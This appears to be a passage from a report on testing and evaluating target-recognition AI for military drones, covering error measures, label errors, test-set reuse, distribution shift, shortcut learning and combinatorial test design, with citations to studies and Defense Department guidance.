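Testers can measure recall on the targets and the false-alarm rate on the non-targets, then calculate precision for whatever proportion of targets planners expect, so the dataset does not have to contain a thousand non-targets for every target. This works only if the non-targets in the dataset resemble the ones the drone will encounter. A model that rarely mistakes a parked car for a tank may mistake a tractor for one much more often.

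Accuracy is a poor guide when targets are rare. A popular alternative is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which gives the two equal weight. A model with 95 per cent precision and 60 per cent recall has an F1 score of about 0.74, and so does a model with the two figures swapped. The first model misses 40 per cent of the tanks, while 40 per cent of the objects the second labels as tanks are something else. According to the guidebook, decision makers usually prefer one such model to the other.

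### Wrong and uncertain labels

The calculations so far assume that the testers know the right answer for every object. In practice, people label the images, and they make mistakes. If they mislabelled 2 per cent of the objects, a perfect model would score 98 per cent. It would have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of matching the labels on 299 objects in a row, so the test for a failure rate of 1 per cent would reject nearly every perfect model.

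Label errors can also raise a score. If a labeller mistakes a tractor with a raised loader for a tank, a model that makes the same mistake is marked correct. The model is more likely to do so if the same people labelled its training data, because it will have been trained on their mistakes.

A model's results can help testers find bad labels, according to *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of Defense Department slides. But if testers recheck only the images on which the model and the label disagree, they correct only the label errors that count against the model. The errors that count in its favour remain, because the model and the label agree on those images, so the corrected score is too high. To avoid this, testers would also have to recheck a random sample of the agreements, preferably without showing the labellers the model's output.

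Experts may disagree about what some images show, such as a warm shape twelve pixels wide. Suppose labellers dispute 50 out of 1,000 images, and the model gets 931 of the other 950 right. It scores 98 per cent if the testers drop the disputed images, but the drone will still encounter images like them in use. If the testers keep them, the model scores anything from 93.1 to 98.1 per cent, depending on how they settle the disputes.

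### Choosing a model by its test score

A developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score is partly selecting for luck. Suppose 100 versions all have a true accuracy of 90 per cent and make unrelated errors on a test set of 1,000 images. The best of them will score about 92.4 per cent. If the developer drew up the list of versions before seeing any results, a statistician can correct for the number tried. The correction is much harder if the developer used each result to decide what to try next.

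Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how misleading this can be, using data in which there was nothing to learn. They generated records that each consisted of 10,000 random numbers and a random label with two possible values. They put 10,000 records in a training set and another 10,000 in a holdout set, which is another name for test data kept back from training. Then they simulated a fairly ordinary analysis:

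1. For each of the 10,000 attributes, the analyst works out how strongly it correlates with the label in the training set and in the holdout set.
2. She keeps the attributes whose correlations point the same way in both sets and exceed a small threshold.
3. From these she picks the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set, and lets them vote on the label.
4. She measures the accuracy of this vote on the holdout set.

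The classifier scored over 63 per cent on the holdout set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent on random labels. The analyst had used that set to pick the 500 attributes, each of which happened to correlate slightly with its labels in the right direction. A weapon developer who repeatedly uses one test set to choose features, thresholds and stopping points also passes information from the test set into the model, though probably less of it.

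As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues proposed putting a program between the analyst and the holdout set. The program compares a model's result on the training set with its result on the holdout set. If the two are close, it confirms only that. If not, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. This reveals so little about the holdout set that the analyst can safely ask a huge number of questions, as long as few of them expose overfitting (fitting the quirks of particular data). In the experiment, this removed the false 63 per cent. But "close" meant within about four percentage points, which is too coarse for a weapon that must fail less than 1 per cent of the time. The mathematical guarantee also assumes independent records, so it would not hold for neighbouring video frames.

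#### Evidence from public benchmarks

It is less clear how much damage reuse does in practice. Image-recognition researchers compared their models on the same public test sets for years, which should have given them ample chance to overfit. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) checked for this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* by building a new test set for a popular collection of small photographs, keeping it as close to the original data distribution as they could. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 per cent across a broad range of models.

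Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, which suggests that reuse of the old test set did not cause the fall. If it had, newer models should have lost the most, because their developers had had more time to adapt to that set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), a larger study, found the same pattern. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet, a much bigger collection, but each percentage point that models had gained on the old test sets corresponded to more than one point on the new ones. The paper concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because the models had overfitted to the old test sets.

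These results suggest that a test set can still show which of two models is better after years of public use. They are less reassuring about a weapon, because its test set may contain only a few hundred independent passes and the contractor has a strong financial reason to reach a particular score on it. The public benchmarks are much larger, and no contract depended on reaching a required score on them.

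The other reason is that accuracy on ImageNet fell by more than a tenth even though these researchers were trying to reproduce the original tests, with no enemy and no change of climate or camera. They found that scores were highly sensitive to small details of how people had cleaned the data. The models generally kept their ranking, but they were less accurate than the old test sets had suggested. Operational testers need a reliable estimate of how often the weapon will fail, and they can't get one from its ranking against competitors.

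### One score, one version

A score applies only to the version tested, and even ordinary training tends to produce one more version at the end. According to the guidebook, developers usually choose a design with the help of validation data, then train it one last time on the training and validation data combined. The validation score comes from an earlier version, so only a test of the final model shows how that model performs.

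Two versions of a model can have identical scores and fail on different objects. Suppose an old and a new version each get 950 out of 1,000 objects right. Both are right on 920, and each is right on 30 that the other gets wrong. The overall score doesn't show that the new version fails on 30 objects the old one recognised. If those are all tanks seen from above, the update has made the drone worse at its final approach. The National Academies committee on testing Air Force AI said that a retrained model needs to be evaluated under both the old and the newly observed conditions.

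Running both versions on the same images reveals such losses directly, so a fixed test set is worth keeping. However, a high score means less the more often developers see results from those images. A programme can therefore compare versions on a shared test set and keep unseen data for deciding whether a version is good enough. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing provides for both kinds of dataset.

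When developers shrink a network to fit the drone's processor, testers can reuse some of the earlier evidence. One method in the manual is differential testing, in which testers compare the outputs of similar implementations and treat any disagreement as a possible fault. For example, they could run the full network and the compressed one on 100,000 unlabelled frames and find that the two disagree on 500. They would then need to label only those 500. If earlier tests had shown that the full network is wrong on at most 1 per cent of such frames, the compressed one can be wrong on at most about 1.5 per cent, because any frame it gets wrong is either one that the full network also gets wrong or one on which the two disagree. This bound applies only to frames of the same kind, and the comparison will not uncover errors that the two networks share.

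If a new camera has different noise or a different resolution, images from the old camera no longer represent the images the network will receive, even if the network's weights have not changed. Testers then need new images, or at least good evidence that the difference does not matter.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) turns much of this into rules. Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the models, and what retesting has to follow. They must also use version records to track changes in the inputs and outputs of AI components. A programme's test strategy has to list the measures of effectiveness and suitability that need re-evaluation as the system evolves, for example when it gains new sensors or data feeds. The manual also states that a system is likely to contain several models, each perhaps with its own training data, and tells testers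 to consider both the individual models and their combined results. A new tracker could therefore require new evidence about the whole drone even if the classifier had not changed.

### What evaluators were told in 2021

Most of these problems were familiar to defence researchers before the current rules existed. Recommendations written for the Pentagon's model evaluators in 2021 asked them to do four things:

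- build test datasets large and varied enough to represent future data;
- keep test data separate from the data used to design the model;
- measure how performance changes when inputs change slightly, both at random and in the most damaging way;
- test the model on data from outside the distribution it was trained on.

They distinguished between having enough images and having the right ones. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but does not correct bias in what the testers collected. They also said that the defence community had often not followed good practice in machine learning.

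The advice was not to reuse test data once a developer had received it, and preferably to use a completely new test set for each test event. Alternatively, the evaluator could send unlabelled images and score the developer's answers, or obtain the developer's model and run it in private. Obtaining the model seems safer, since a developer who receives unlabelled images can still label them. Evaluators could also ask developers to predict their test scores, because a large gap between prediction and result is a sign of overfitting.

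The Department of Defense's manual kept the central ideas, including withheld and out-of-distribution data, and calls for robust statistical analysis. It does not call for developers to predict their scores, or for the graphs recommended in 2021, which plot a model's performance against the size of a disturbance to its inputs. It does give robustness against adversarial inputs as an example of what testers should measure.

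According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, the government sometimes cannot query a model separately from the system that contains it. Testers then have to work from the behaviour of the complete system, and the guidebook suggests testing for typical machine-learning failures, such as large reactions to small changes in the input.

The guidebook is also less strict than the manual about where independent test data come from. It describes a common practice in which developers set aside 10 to 30 per cent of the training dataset for testing and may give some of this to outside testers as an independent test dataset. It advises checking that the parts are statistically similar. Keeping the outside testers' part hidden from the developer protects against overfitting through reuse, but that part will still lack any conditions missing from the original dataset.

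## Why can one dataset not represent the battlefield?

The Pentagon's guidance calls for operationally representative test data, but a sample can only be representative of a particular population. A pollster can sample at random from a list of voters, or something close to one. To do the same for a weapon, testers would need a list of every object its sensor will see in combat, along with the weather, the viewing angle and any nearby objects. Nobody can write this list because the engagements have not happened yet.

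The population of objects a weapon encounters also changes over time. Tank crews have strong reasons to change how their tanks look, especially after the weapon has destroyed other tanks, so a dataset that matched the fighting in July could be a poor match by December. Testers cannot draw objects at random from the conditions of use, so they choose conditions that seem important, and their statistics describe only those conditions.

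### Which error rate applies?

Suppose a drone's recognition model misses 5 per cent of armoured vehicles across all the places where an army might use it (the numbers are invented). In one town, where vehicles stand under trees and between walls, it misses 15 per cent. Three weeks later the enemy has learned to hide its vehicles better, and the model misses 40 per cent of them there. All three figures are correct, each for a different group of vehicles. A tank in the town after those three weeks belongs to all three groups, so it is unclear which figure gives the chance that the drone will miss it.

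One event belongs to many classes, and its probability seems to depend on which class you put it in. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A common answer is to use the narrowest class with good data, but data run out quickly as the class gets narrower. Testers might have 10,000 images of armoured vehicles, 60 from towns like the one where the weapon will be used, and none from after the enemy adapted, which is the class the commander cares about.

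A programme that reports a 5 per cent miss rate has chosen a reference class, even if nobody discussed the choice. The figure would be more useful if the programme stated that class, for example "uncovered armoured vehicles on open ground in summer, seen from one to two kilometres away". A commander could then at least see that the figure does not apply in a town.

### Three kinds of change

A dataset reflects how often each image, x, occurs together with each correct label, y. Statisticians distinguish changes in this relationship, known as distribution shift, by which part of it changes:

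| What changes | Example | What testers can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: P(x) changes, but the right label for a given image, P(y given x), does not | Snow covers the tanks and the ground | Little; they need images of the new conditions |
| Class frequencies: P(y) changes, but the appearance of each class, P(x given y), does not | The drone moves from the front line to a farming district | Measured recall and false-alarm rates, recombined for the new mix |
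| Label meaning: P(y given x) changes | The enemy starts to use captured tanks, so an image that used to show a friendly tank may now show an enemy one | The images, but not their labels |

Real changes in conditions usually have several effects at once. Winter alters how vehicles look and also empties the fields of tractors. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that detectors lose accuracy when the geography changes, but that existing aerial benchmarks cannot show why, because too many other things differ between their images. Simulation is one way to separate the causes. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides aerial images simulated under six kinds of weather, along with six baseline detectors. However, simulated fog may not affect a detector the way real fog does.

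### Place and season

Two older experiments measured how models perform in a new place. Pulella, Sica and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used 60 satellite radar images of five airports, with 1,614 labelled aircraft of four types, in *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery* (2024). Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. The researchers first split the images at random, so every airport could appear in both the training and the test data. One task was to pick out a single type of aircraft from everything else. A small network they designed found 185 of 191 such aircraft, and InceptionV3, a standard network, found 188.

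They then tested the networks on an airport that was not in the training data. InceptionV3 found 81 of 95 aircraft, while the small network found only 41. (The paper lists the small network's recall as 71.6 per cent, but its other scores show that this figure is the average of the network's recall on aircraft and its perfect recall on background patches.) The small network's overall accuracy was still 92.6 per cent, because most of the test patches did not contain the aircraft.

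In another test, both networks were trained without winter images of one airport and then tested on winter images. They found 51 and 53 per cent of the aircraft, compared with 99 per cent or more under the random split. Snow can look about as bright on radar as an aircraft's tail and fuselage. The winter test contained only a few dozen aircraft, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a drop of almost half is too large to be due to chance.

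In *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2*, Van Etten of IQT Labs, part of an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, examined a model that finds and identifies aircraft in ordinary satellite photographs. Of the 75 test locations, 30 also appeared in the training data, though in pictures from different days, and 45 were new. The model's score was 43 per cent higher at the familiar locations. The difference was small for most aircraft types, so a few types, such as the Chinese H-6 bomber, seem to account for much of the gap. A tester who saw only the average might wrongly expect a moderate loss for every type at a new airfield.

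### Sensor and viewing angle

In the best-known military case, from 2021, the US Air Force tested an experimental target-recognition program on data from two sensors. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program performed well on data from the first sensor, which viewed the scene at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. On data from the second, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Major General Daniel Simpson, although its confidence in its answers was 90 per cent.

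People often misreport this case. The 90 per cent was the program's own confidence, not an earlier test score. Military Times later wrote that the 25 per cent came from "real conditions", but the original article describes a test in which the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed. The story, summarised in Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021), rests on a general's spoken remarks and does not include the number of images. It is good evidence that such a failure occurred, but not of how large the loss usually is. The overconfidence is at least as worrying as the errors, because a drone designed to break off its attack when its confidence drops would have continued here.

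Controlled experiments show that a change in angle alone can greatly reduce how many aircraft a network finds. Pulella and colleagues trained two networks without any radar images taken at angles between 40 and 45 degrees, then tested them on those images. The networks found 45 and 66 per cent of the aircraft, compared with 99 per cent or more when the images were split at random between training and testing.

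Shaya (2026) measured the effect more systematically in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a preprint by a single researcher. It uses *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a radar dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle intended to replace an outdated military one. Shaya trained networks on images taken at one or more of four depression angles (how steeply the radar points down) and tested them at the others, always with 230 training images per vehicle type. Networks trained at one angle got 83 to 89 per cent right at that angle. Across all combinations of training angles, average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

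Training on both sides of the test angle hardly helped. When tested at 45 degrees, a network trained only on 30-degree images got 71.0 per cent right, and one trained on 30- and 60-degree images got 71.3 per cent. Adding 15-degree images to the 30-degree ones reduced accuracy to 63.9 per cent, because the total number of images was fixed and fewer came from the closest angle. Adding angles might help if the total number of images were larger, but Shaya did not test this.

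### Clutter, cover and shortcuts

A network learns whatever separates the classes in its training data, which may not be the objects themselves. If every tank in the training images stands on mud and every truck on tarmac, the network can get a perfect score by recognising mud. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A test set from the same collection will not reveal the shortcut, because the tanks in it stand on mud too.

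You can check for shortcuts by removing the object from the images. Shaya did this with MSTAR, the older military dataset, which contains radar images of ten types of vehicle. A modern network classified 99.1 per cent of the complete images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the centre of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained the network again. It still classified 73.3 per cent correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Researchers had known about this problem in MSTAR since 2004. In the newer dataset, which has 40 vehicle types, the network got 90.8 per cent right with complete images and 63.3 per cent with the vehicles removed.

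A network that relies on the background to recognise vehicles can fail when the scene changes. Shaya trained networks on images of vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, then tested them on vehicles at a factory, in a town and in woodland. Accuracy was 96.8 per cent on new images from the training scenes and 22.8 per cent in the new scenes. A network trained on the vehicle alone, with its surroundings blanked out, reached 30.8 per cent in the new scenes, so training with the background had lowered accuracy there.

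But removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. Some ground remained visible around each vehicle, which may account for part of the remaining loss. The vehicles' own radar echoes probably also changed in ways the network had not learned to handle. Shortcuts therefore cause some of the failure, but a programme that removed them would still need to test in new scenes.

Partial cover can have a similar effect. A wall may hide the one part of the tank that the network relies on, and testing on images of fully visible tanks will not show which part that is. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists occlusion, pose changes, moving parts and deformed shapes among the effects that a robust system must withstand.

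### Rare objects, look-alikes and battle damage

Collections of real images contain many examples of a few things and very few of everything else. *Transfer Learning for Aided Target Recognition* (Rivera, Mendoza-Schrock and Diehl, 2020) reports that two of the 60 classes in xView, a large public set of satellite images, make up 90 per cent of the samples. Military equipment is often rarer still. In Van Etten's experiment, the score for the MiG-29, the rarest aircraft, rose more than twentyfold when he added synthetic images to the training data. The original score must have been below 0.05, since the maximum is 1.

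The number of training examples explained only about a tenth of the differences in score between aircraft types. The Su-27 fighter scored badly mainly because the model confused it with the MiG-31. For a weapon, the worst confusions are between military and civilian vehicles, and a test dataset can reveal them only if it includes the civilian vehicles that the model confuses with military ones. A dataset with hundreds of parked cars may not include a tractor with a raised loader, which a model might mistake for a military vehicle.

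If a vehicle is missing from the training data, the model will often label it as one that is present. Shaya tested a milder version of this. Networks learned 30 vehicle types from images at both 15 and 60 degrees, and another ten only from images at 15 degrees. They correctly identified 9.0 per cent of the 60-degree images of those ten types. When none of the 40 types had training images at 60 degrees, accuracy was 22.4 per cent, so adding 60-degree images of the other vehicles had made the networks worse at recognising these ten. The networks assigned 89.5 per cent of these images to one of the 30 other types, apparently because they had learned to associate the steep view with those 30. These were all civilian vehicles, but a weapon's model could presumably mistake a bus missing from its training data for a military truck it was trained on in the same way.

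Battle damage changes the sensor data and sometimes the correct label. A tank without its turret looks different on any sensor. If it can still move, it is probably still a target, but if it has burnt out, an attack on it wastes a munition and may endanger people nearby. Labellers need a rule for such cases, and the rule may change during a war, for instance if the enemy starts to shelter troops behind wrecks. None of the experiments described here measured how damage affects accuracy.

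### Enemy deception

An enemy chooses its camouflage and decoys to confuse sensors, whereas snow confuses them only by chance. How often an appearance occurs in a test dataset therefore does not limit how often the enemy can use it. Suppose a model fails whenever vehicles have a certain appearance, and 2 per cent of the test images show it. The failure adds at most two percentage points to the overall error rate measured in the test. If the enemy discovers the weakness and can give all its vehicles that appearance, the model will miss nearly all of them.

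An enemy may be able to fool a model without having access to it. *Synthetic Data for Object Detection* (Fang, 2026), a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that realistic computer-designed camouflage reduced the performance of vehicle detectors, including some its designer had no access to, and that the effect carried over to physical objects. The experiments used research detectors, not weapons, but testers should not assume that keeping a model secret protects it from this kind of attack.

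### Equal scores, different failures

Training usually starts from random weights, so the same procedure can produce many different networks. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), most of them from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, looked at how much this matters. They trained 50 networks, differing only in their starting weights, to recognise ten types of vehicle in simulated radar images. The networks scored between 88 and 97 per cent on new data much like the training data, but between 11 and 96 per cent on 114 real images of two of the vehicle types, taken from a much steeper angle.

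The scores on familiar data gave little warning. The researchers examined four of the networks closely, and three comparisons between them are worth setting out:

| Test images | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, like the training data | 95.7% | 93.7% | 94.3% | 96.1% |
| Real, at familiar angles | 69.0% | 79.9% | 81.1% | 87.2% |
| Real, at the steeper angle | 26.3% | 67.5% | 44.7% | 80.7% |

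Networks A and D scored almost the same on the simulated images but 54 points apart at the new, steeper angle. The real images at familiar angles would have shown testers A's weakness but not C's, because C scored slightly better than B on both familiar datasets and much worse at the new angle. In the aircraft study, two designs were also less than two points apart at familiar airports but more than 40 apart at the new one.

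Rainey and colleagues also asked whether testers could predict errors from how unfamiliar an image is to the network. They measured how far each image lay from the nearest training example in the network's internal representation, and flagged the distant ones. Across the four networks, this method flagged 48 to 92 per cent of the simulated images without added noise, but the networks classified 91 to 99 per cent of those images correctly. At the steeper angle, it flagged the most images for network D, which made the fewest mistakes. A measure like this can help testers find new conditions, but they still have to test how the model performs in them.

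### Average use and rare dangers

If planners somehow knew how often the drone would meet each condition, testers could build a dataset in the same proportions, and the score would estimate average performance in use. But if a bus stands beside the target in one engagement out of 1,000, a dataset of 5,000 scenes would contain about five with a bus, far too few to show how often the drone would endanger the passengers.

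Testers could instead include a bus in half of the scenes. If the model is right in 98 per cent of scenes without a bus and 60 per cent of scenes with one, it scores 79 per cent overall. The testers now have 2,500 scenes from which to estimate the 60 per cent figure, as they wanted. However, the overall score no longer describes average use, where the model would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

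Statisticians can recover the average by weighting each group of scenes by its true frequency, but testers usually don't know that frequency. If buses were present in one engagement out of 20, the average would be 96.1 per cent rather than 98. The choice also arises in ordinary research. Rivera and colleagues selected 1,000 samples of each class from xView so that common classes would not dominate their comparison. This was reasonable for comparing methods, but the resulting accuracy applies when every class is equally common.

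One dataset cannot both estimate ordinary performance well and concentrate on dangerous cases. A programme needs a separate set of scenes for each purpose, or at least separate scores, because a single combined score makes both results harder to interpret.

### The argument from the state space

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, argue that representative sampling fails for autonomous systems in general. They wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

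1. An autonomous system's decision depends on more than its current input. It also depends on what the system has in memory, on the mission, and on the actions available to it.
2. The number of combinations of these, the "state space", is far too large for anyone to list or test in full.
3. A small change in the input can lead to a very different decision, so testers cannot safely estimate what happens between the points they tested.
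4. Random sampling does not solve this, because nobody knows how often each combination will occur in use, even without an enemy.

The size of the state space does not by itself prevent testers from estimating the average error rate. A random sample of 1,000 voters gives about the same margin of error for a small country as for a huge one. Likewise, if testers could draw system states at random with the right frequencies, they could estimate the average error rate well without listing every state. The obstacle to this estimate is therefore the one described in the fourth step. Size becomes a serious obstacle when testers look for the worst failures, because a random sample will probably miss a small group of states where the system does something terrible.

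When testing image recognition, it is easy to overlook how earlier frames affect a drone's decisions. A drone that has tracked an object as a tank for ten seconds may attack based on a blurred frame that it would have ignored if it had seen that frame first. A dataset of separate images contains no such history, so it could not represent the drone's decisions even if it represented every image perfectly.

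IDA's researchers also warned that machines with the same design and training will tend to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. If 100 drones made independent errors 1 per cent of the time, about one of them would misidentify a given tractor. If they all carry the same network and see the tractor from similar angles, it is more accurate to expect either none or nearly all of them to misidentify it. The average error rate can be the same in both cases, but the consequences are very different.

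Sparrow and colleagues exempt simple automated systems from this argument. Anti-lock brakes, for example, respond to a few measurements, and testers can check those responses thoroughly. For more complex systems, they recommend searching for problem areas and recording what happens inside the system, so that engineers can tell whether perception, reasoning or the choice of action went wrong. They would combine all the available evidence into an argument that the system is dependable. Engineers already do something similar for explosives, where the acceptable chance of a catastrophic failure may be below one in a million, a rate that no affordable number of trials could demonstrate.

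### Will larger datasets and foundation models solve this?

A model trained on enough varied data might cope with new places and angles, so testers would have less need to match the battlefield exactly. Some evidence supports this. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set, the models that scored best on the old images generally also scored best on the new ones. In Van Etten's work, synthetic images improved results most for the rarest aircraft.

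In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt vehicle detectors trained on one region to another, such as from New Zealand to Utah. The team, from Carnegie Mellon, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, used a generative model to create labelled images in the style of the new region. Detectors trained with these images scored 4 to 23 per cent higher on a standard measure of detection accuracy than detectors trained only on the original region.

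However, the method needs real images from the new region, each labeled to show whether it contains a vehicle. Cars in Utah are easy to photograph, but an enemy's vehicles are much harder to photograph on its own territory before a war. Images collected before a war also cannot show camouflage that the enemy has not yet invented.

Foundation models, which learn general features from very large datasets before being adapted to a task, have had mixed results on aerial and radar images. Shaya compared SARATR-X, trained on about 180,000 radar images, with a network first trained on ordinary photographs. On complete images of familiar scenes, their scores were within half a percentage point of each other. With the vehicles blanked out, SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher, so it had learned more from the background. Both did poorly in new scenes, where SARATR-X identified 16.8 per cent of the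 vehicles correctly and the other network 22.8 per cent. The dataset's creators had found the opposite order, with 19.5 per cent for SARATR-X and 16.5 per cent for the other network, so the ranking seems to depend on how the networks are trained.

Fang and colleagues found that more general models, trained on images and text, also performed poorly at recognising and locating cars from the air without further training. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested detectors that look for whatever a user names in words. The best scored an F1 of only 0.53 on the easiest set of aerial images, and scores fell sharply on sets with more crowded scenes and more varied object sizes.

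These results do not rule out the approach, because Shaya tested only one radar foundation model with one training recipe, and 180,000 images are few compared with the collections used to train general-purpose models. Newer or larger models may well do better. But a claim that a model works everywhere still needs evidence from many conditions, and larger training collections make it harder for testers to find images the model has not already seen.

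## How far do pairwise and n-way configurations cover the conditions?

A drone may recognise tanks in fog, at night and in towns, but still miss them in a town on a foggy night. Testers therefore need evidence from combinations of conditions, but ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and no programme will fly a trial in all of them.

Combinatorial testing, which the Pentagon's manual mentions, is a compromise in which testers run a small set of configurations that contains every combination of any two conditions (pairwise) or any n conditions (n-way) at least once. Software engineers have used the pairwise form for decades.

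### From a list of conditions to a set of runs

A factor is a condition that varies, such as light, and its levels are the values that testers use for it, such as day and night. A configuration takes one level of every factor. Much of the method comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose researchers set it out in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010). Applied to the drone, it has six steps:

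1. List the factors that could affect whether the drone recognises a target.
2. Choose a few levels for each. Distance is continuous, so testers have to divide it into bands and assume that a result at one point in a band holds for the rest of it.
3. Exclude impossible combinations. A tank that has been driving for an hour does not have a cold engine.
4. Build a covering array, a table with a column for each factor and a row for each configuration, in which every remaining combination of n levels appears at least once.
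5. Run each row as a trial, or collect images that match it. Testers also need to know the right answer in each case, which the array does not supply.
6. Analyse the failures. Testers list the combinations in the failed runs, cross off any that also occurred in a run that passed, and test the remaining suspects separately.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because deleting an impossible row after building the array also removes any possible pairs that appear only in that row. Testers should exclude only impossible combinations, because an enemy may deliberately create an unlikely one.

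### Three factors in four runs

Suppose testers care about three factors with two levels each: background (open or built-up), light (day or night) and target (exposed or partly covered). There are eight configurations. Four of them are enough for pairwise coverage:

| Run | Background | Light | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Day | Exposed |
| 2 | Open | Night | Partly covered |
| 3 | Built-up | Day | Partly covered |
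| 4 | Built-up | Night | Exposed |

There are three ways to choose two of the three factors, and each choice has four combinations of levels, which makes 12 pairs of levels. Every run contains three of these pairs. Run 1, for example, contains open-day, open-exposed and day-exposed. No pair occurs twice, so the four runs cover all 12.

Now suppose the drone fails only in run 2. None of that run's three levels can be the cause by itself, because the drone passed run 1 on open ground, run 4 at night and run 3 with partial cover. This leaves the pairs open-night, open-covered and night-covered, plus the combination of all three levels. The testers can separate these by changing one factor of run 2 at a time. If the drone passes with an exposed tank, passes by day, and fails again in a built-up area, the likely cause is the pair night-covered.

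The method can also miss a failure completely. If the drone fails only when the tank is partly covered, in a built-up area, at night, it will pass all four runs. The testers could truthfully report 100 per cent pairwise coverage and no failures. Three-way coverage would reveal the failure, but with three factors it requires running all eight configurations.

### Eight factors

The savings grow with the number of factors. A more realistic list for the drone might look like this:

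| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Background | Open ground, farmland, woodland, town |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Distance | Under 1 km, 1 to 2 km, 2 to 3 km, over 3 km |
| Light | Day, twilight, night |
| Viewing angle | Shallow, medium, steep |
| Cover | None, partly hidden, camouflage net |
| Engine | Cold, warm, hot |
| Nearby objects | None, military vehicles, civilian vehicles |

Three factors with four levels each and five with three levels each give 4³ × 3⁵ = 15,552 configurations. Multiplying the numbers of levels in two factors gives the number of pairs between them. The three pairings of four-level factors contribute 48 pairs, the 15 mixed pairings 180, and the ten pairings of three-level factors 90, for a total of 318. The same method gives 2,134 triples.

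One run contains 28 pairs and 56 triples. Since 318 / 28 is a little over 11, you might hope to manage with 12 runs. But background and weather alone have 16 combinations, and a run can contain only one of them, so pairwise coverage takes at least 16 runs. The three four-level factors together have 64 combinations, so three-way coverage takes at least 64. The same reasoning works for larger n:

| n | Combinations to cover | Minimum number of runs |
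|---|---|---|
| 2 | 318 | 16 |
| 3 | 2,134 | 64 |
| 4 | 8,925 | 192 |
| 5 | 23,823 | 576 |
| 6 | 39,636 | 1,728 |

These are lower bounds, and an array that small may not exist. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimated in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) that the number of tests in practice may be as much as two or three times simple minimums like these.

#### How a program builds the array

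Finding the smallest array is very hard. According to *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016), exact methods have succeeded in very few cases, and the best available methods for larger problems are greedy, meaning they make the best choice at each step without looking ahead. One type adds a row at a time and tries to pick the row that covers the most new combinations. Another adds a column at a time, then adds rows to cover the combinations still missing.

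The small case shows how a greedy choice can lead to an unnecessarily long array. After open-day-exposed, a program might pick built-up-night-covered, which adds three new pairs, the most any row could add. But every remaining row then adds only two. Six pairs are left, so the program needs three more rows, for a total of five instead of four. Both arrays cover every pair, but they contain different triples. The longer array is the better test here because only it happens to include the configuration in which the drone fails.

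#### What makes an array grow

For k factors with v levels each, the number of rows needed for n-way coverage grows roughly in proportion to vⁿ log k. (NIST writes t for what is n here.)

A simple procedure in *Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (2020) helps explain why the number of rows grows with the logarithm of the number of factors. The program generates rows at random and keeps a row only if it covers at least an average share of the combinations still missing. With four levels per factor, a random row has a 1 in 16 chance of containing any particular pair, so each row the program keeps covers at least a sixteenth of the missing pairs. Doubling the number of factors roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and about 22 extra rows make up for that, whether the test started with eight factors or 80.

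In the guide by Kuhn and colleagues, 13 tests cover all the triples for ten factors with two levels each. For 34 such factors, 33 tests are enough, although there are 17 billion configurations. Covering every triple takes many more tests if they are chosen at random. For ten factors with four levels each, an array needs 151 tests, while random choice takes more than 900.

However, each increase of one in n multiplies the number of runs by about v. Including another factor adds few runs, so testers who are unsure whether engine temperature matters should probably include it. They should be more careful about adding levels or requiring a higher n for every factor. Some tools can use a higher n for selected factors only. In the eight-factor example, testers could cover every combination of background, weather, light and cover, which takes at least 144 runs, and cover only pairs among the rest.

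### How many factors does a failure need?

Testing combinations of a few factors makes sense only if most failures depend on a few factors. NIST began to study this in 1999. Its researchers went through reports of known software failures and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each one. Kuhn and colleagues collected the results in 2010. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of factors:

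| Application | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
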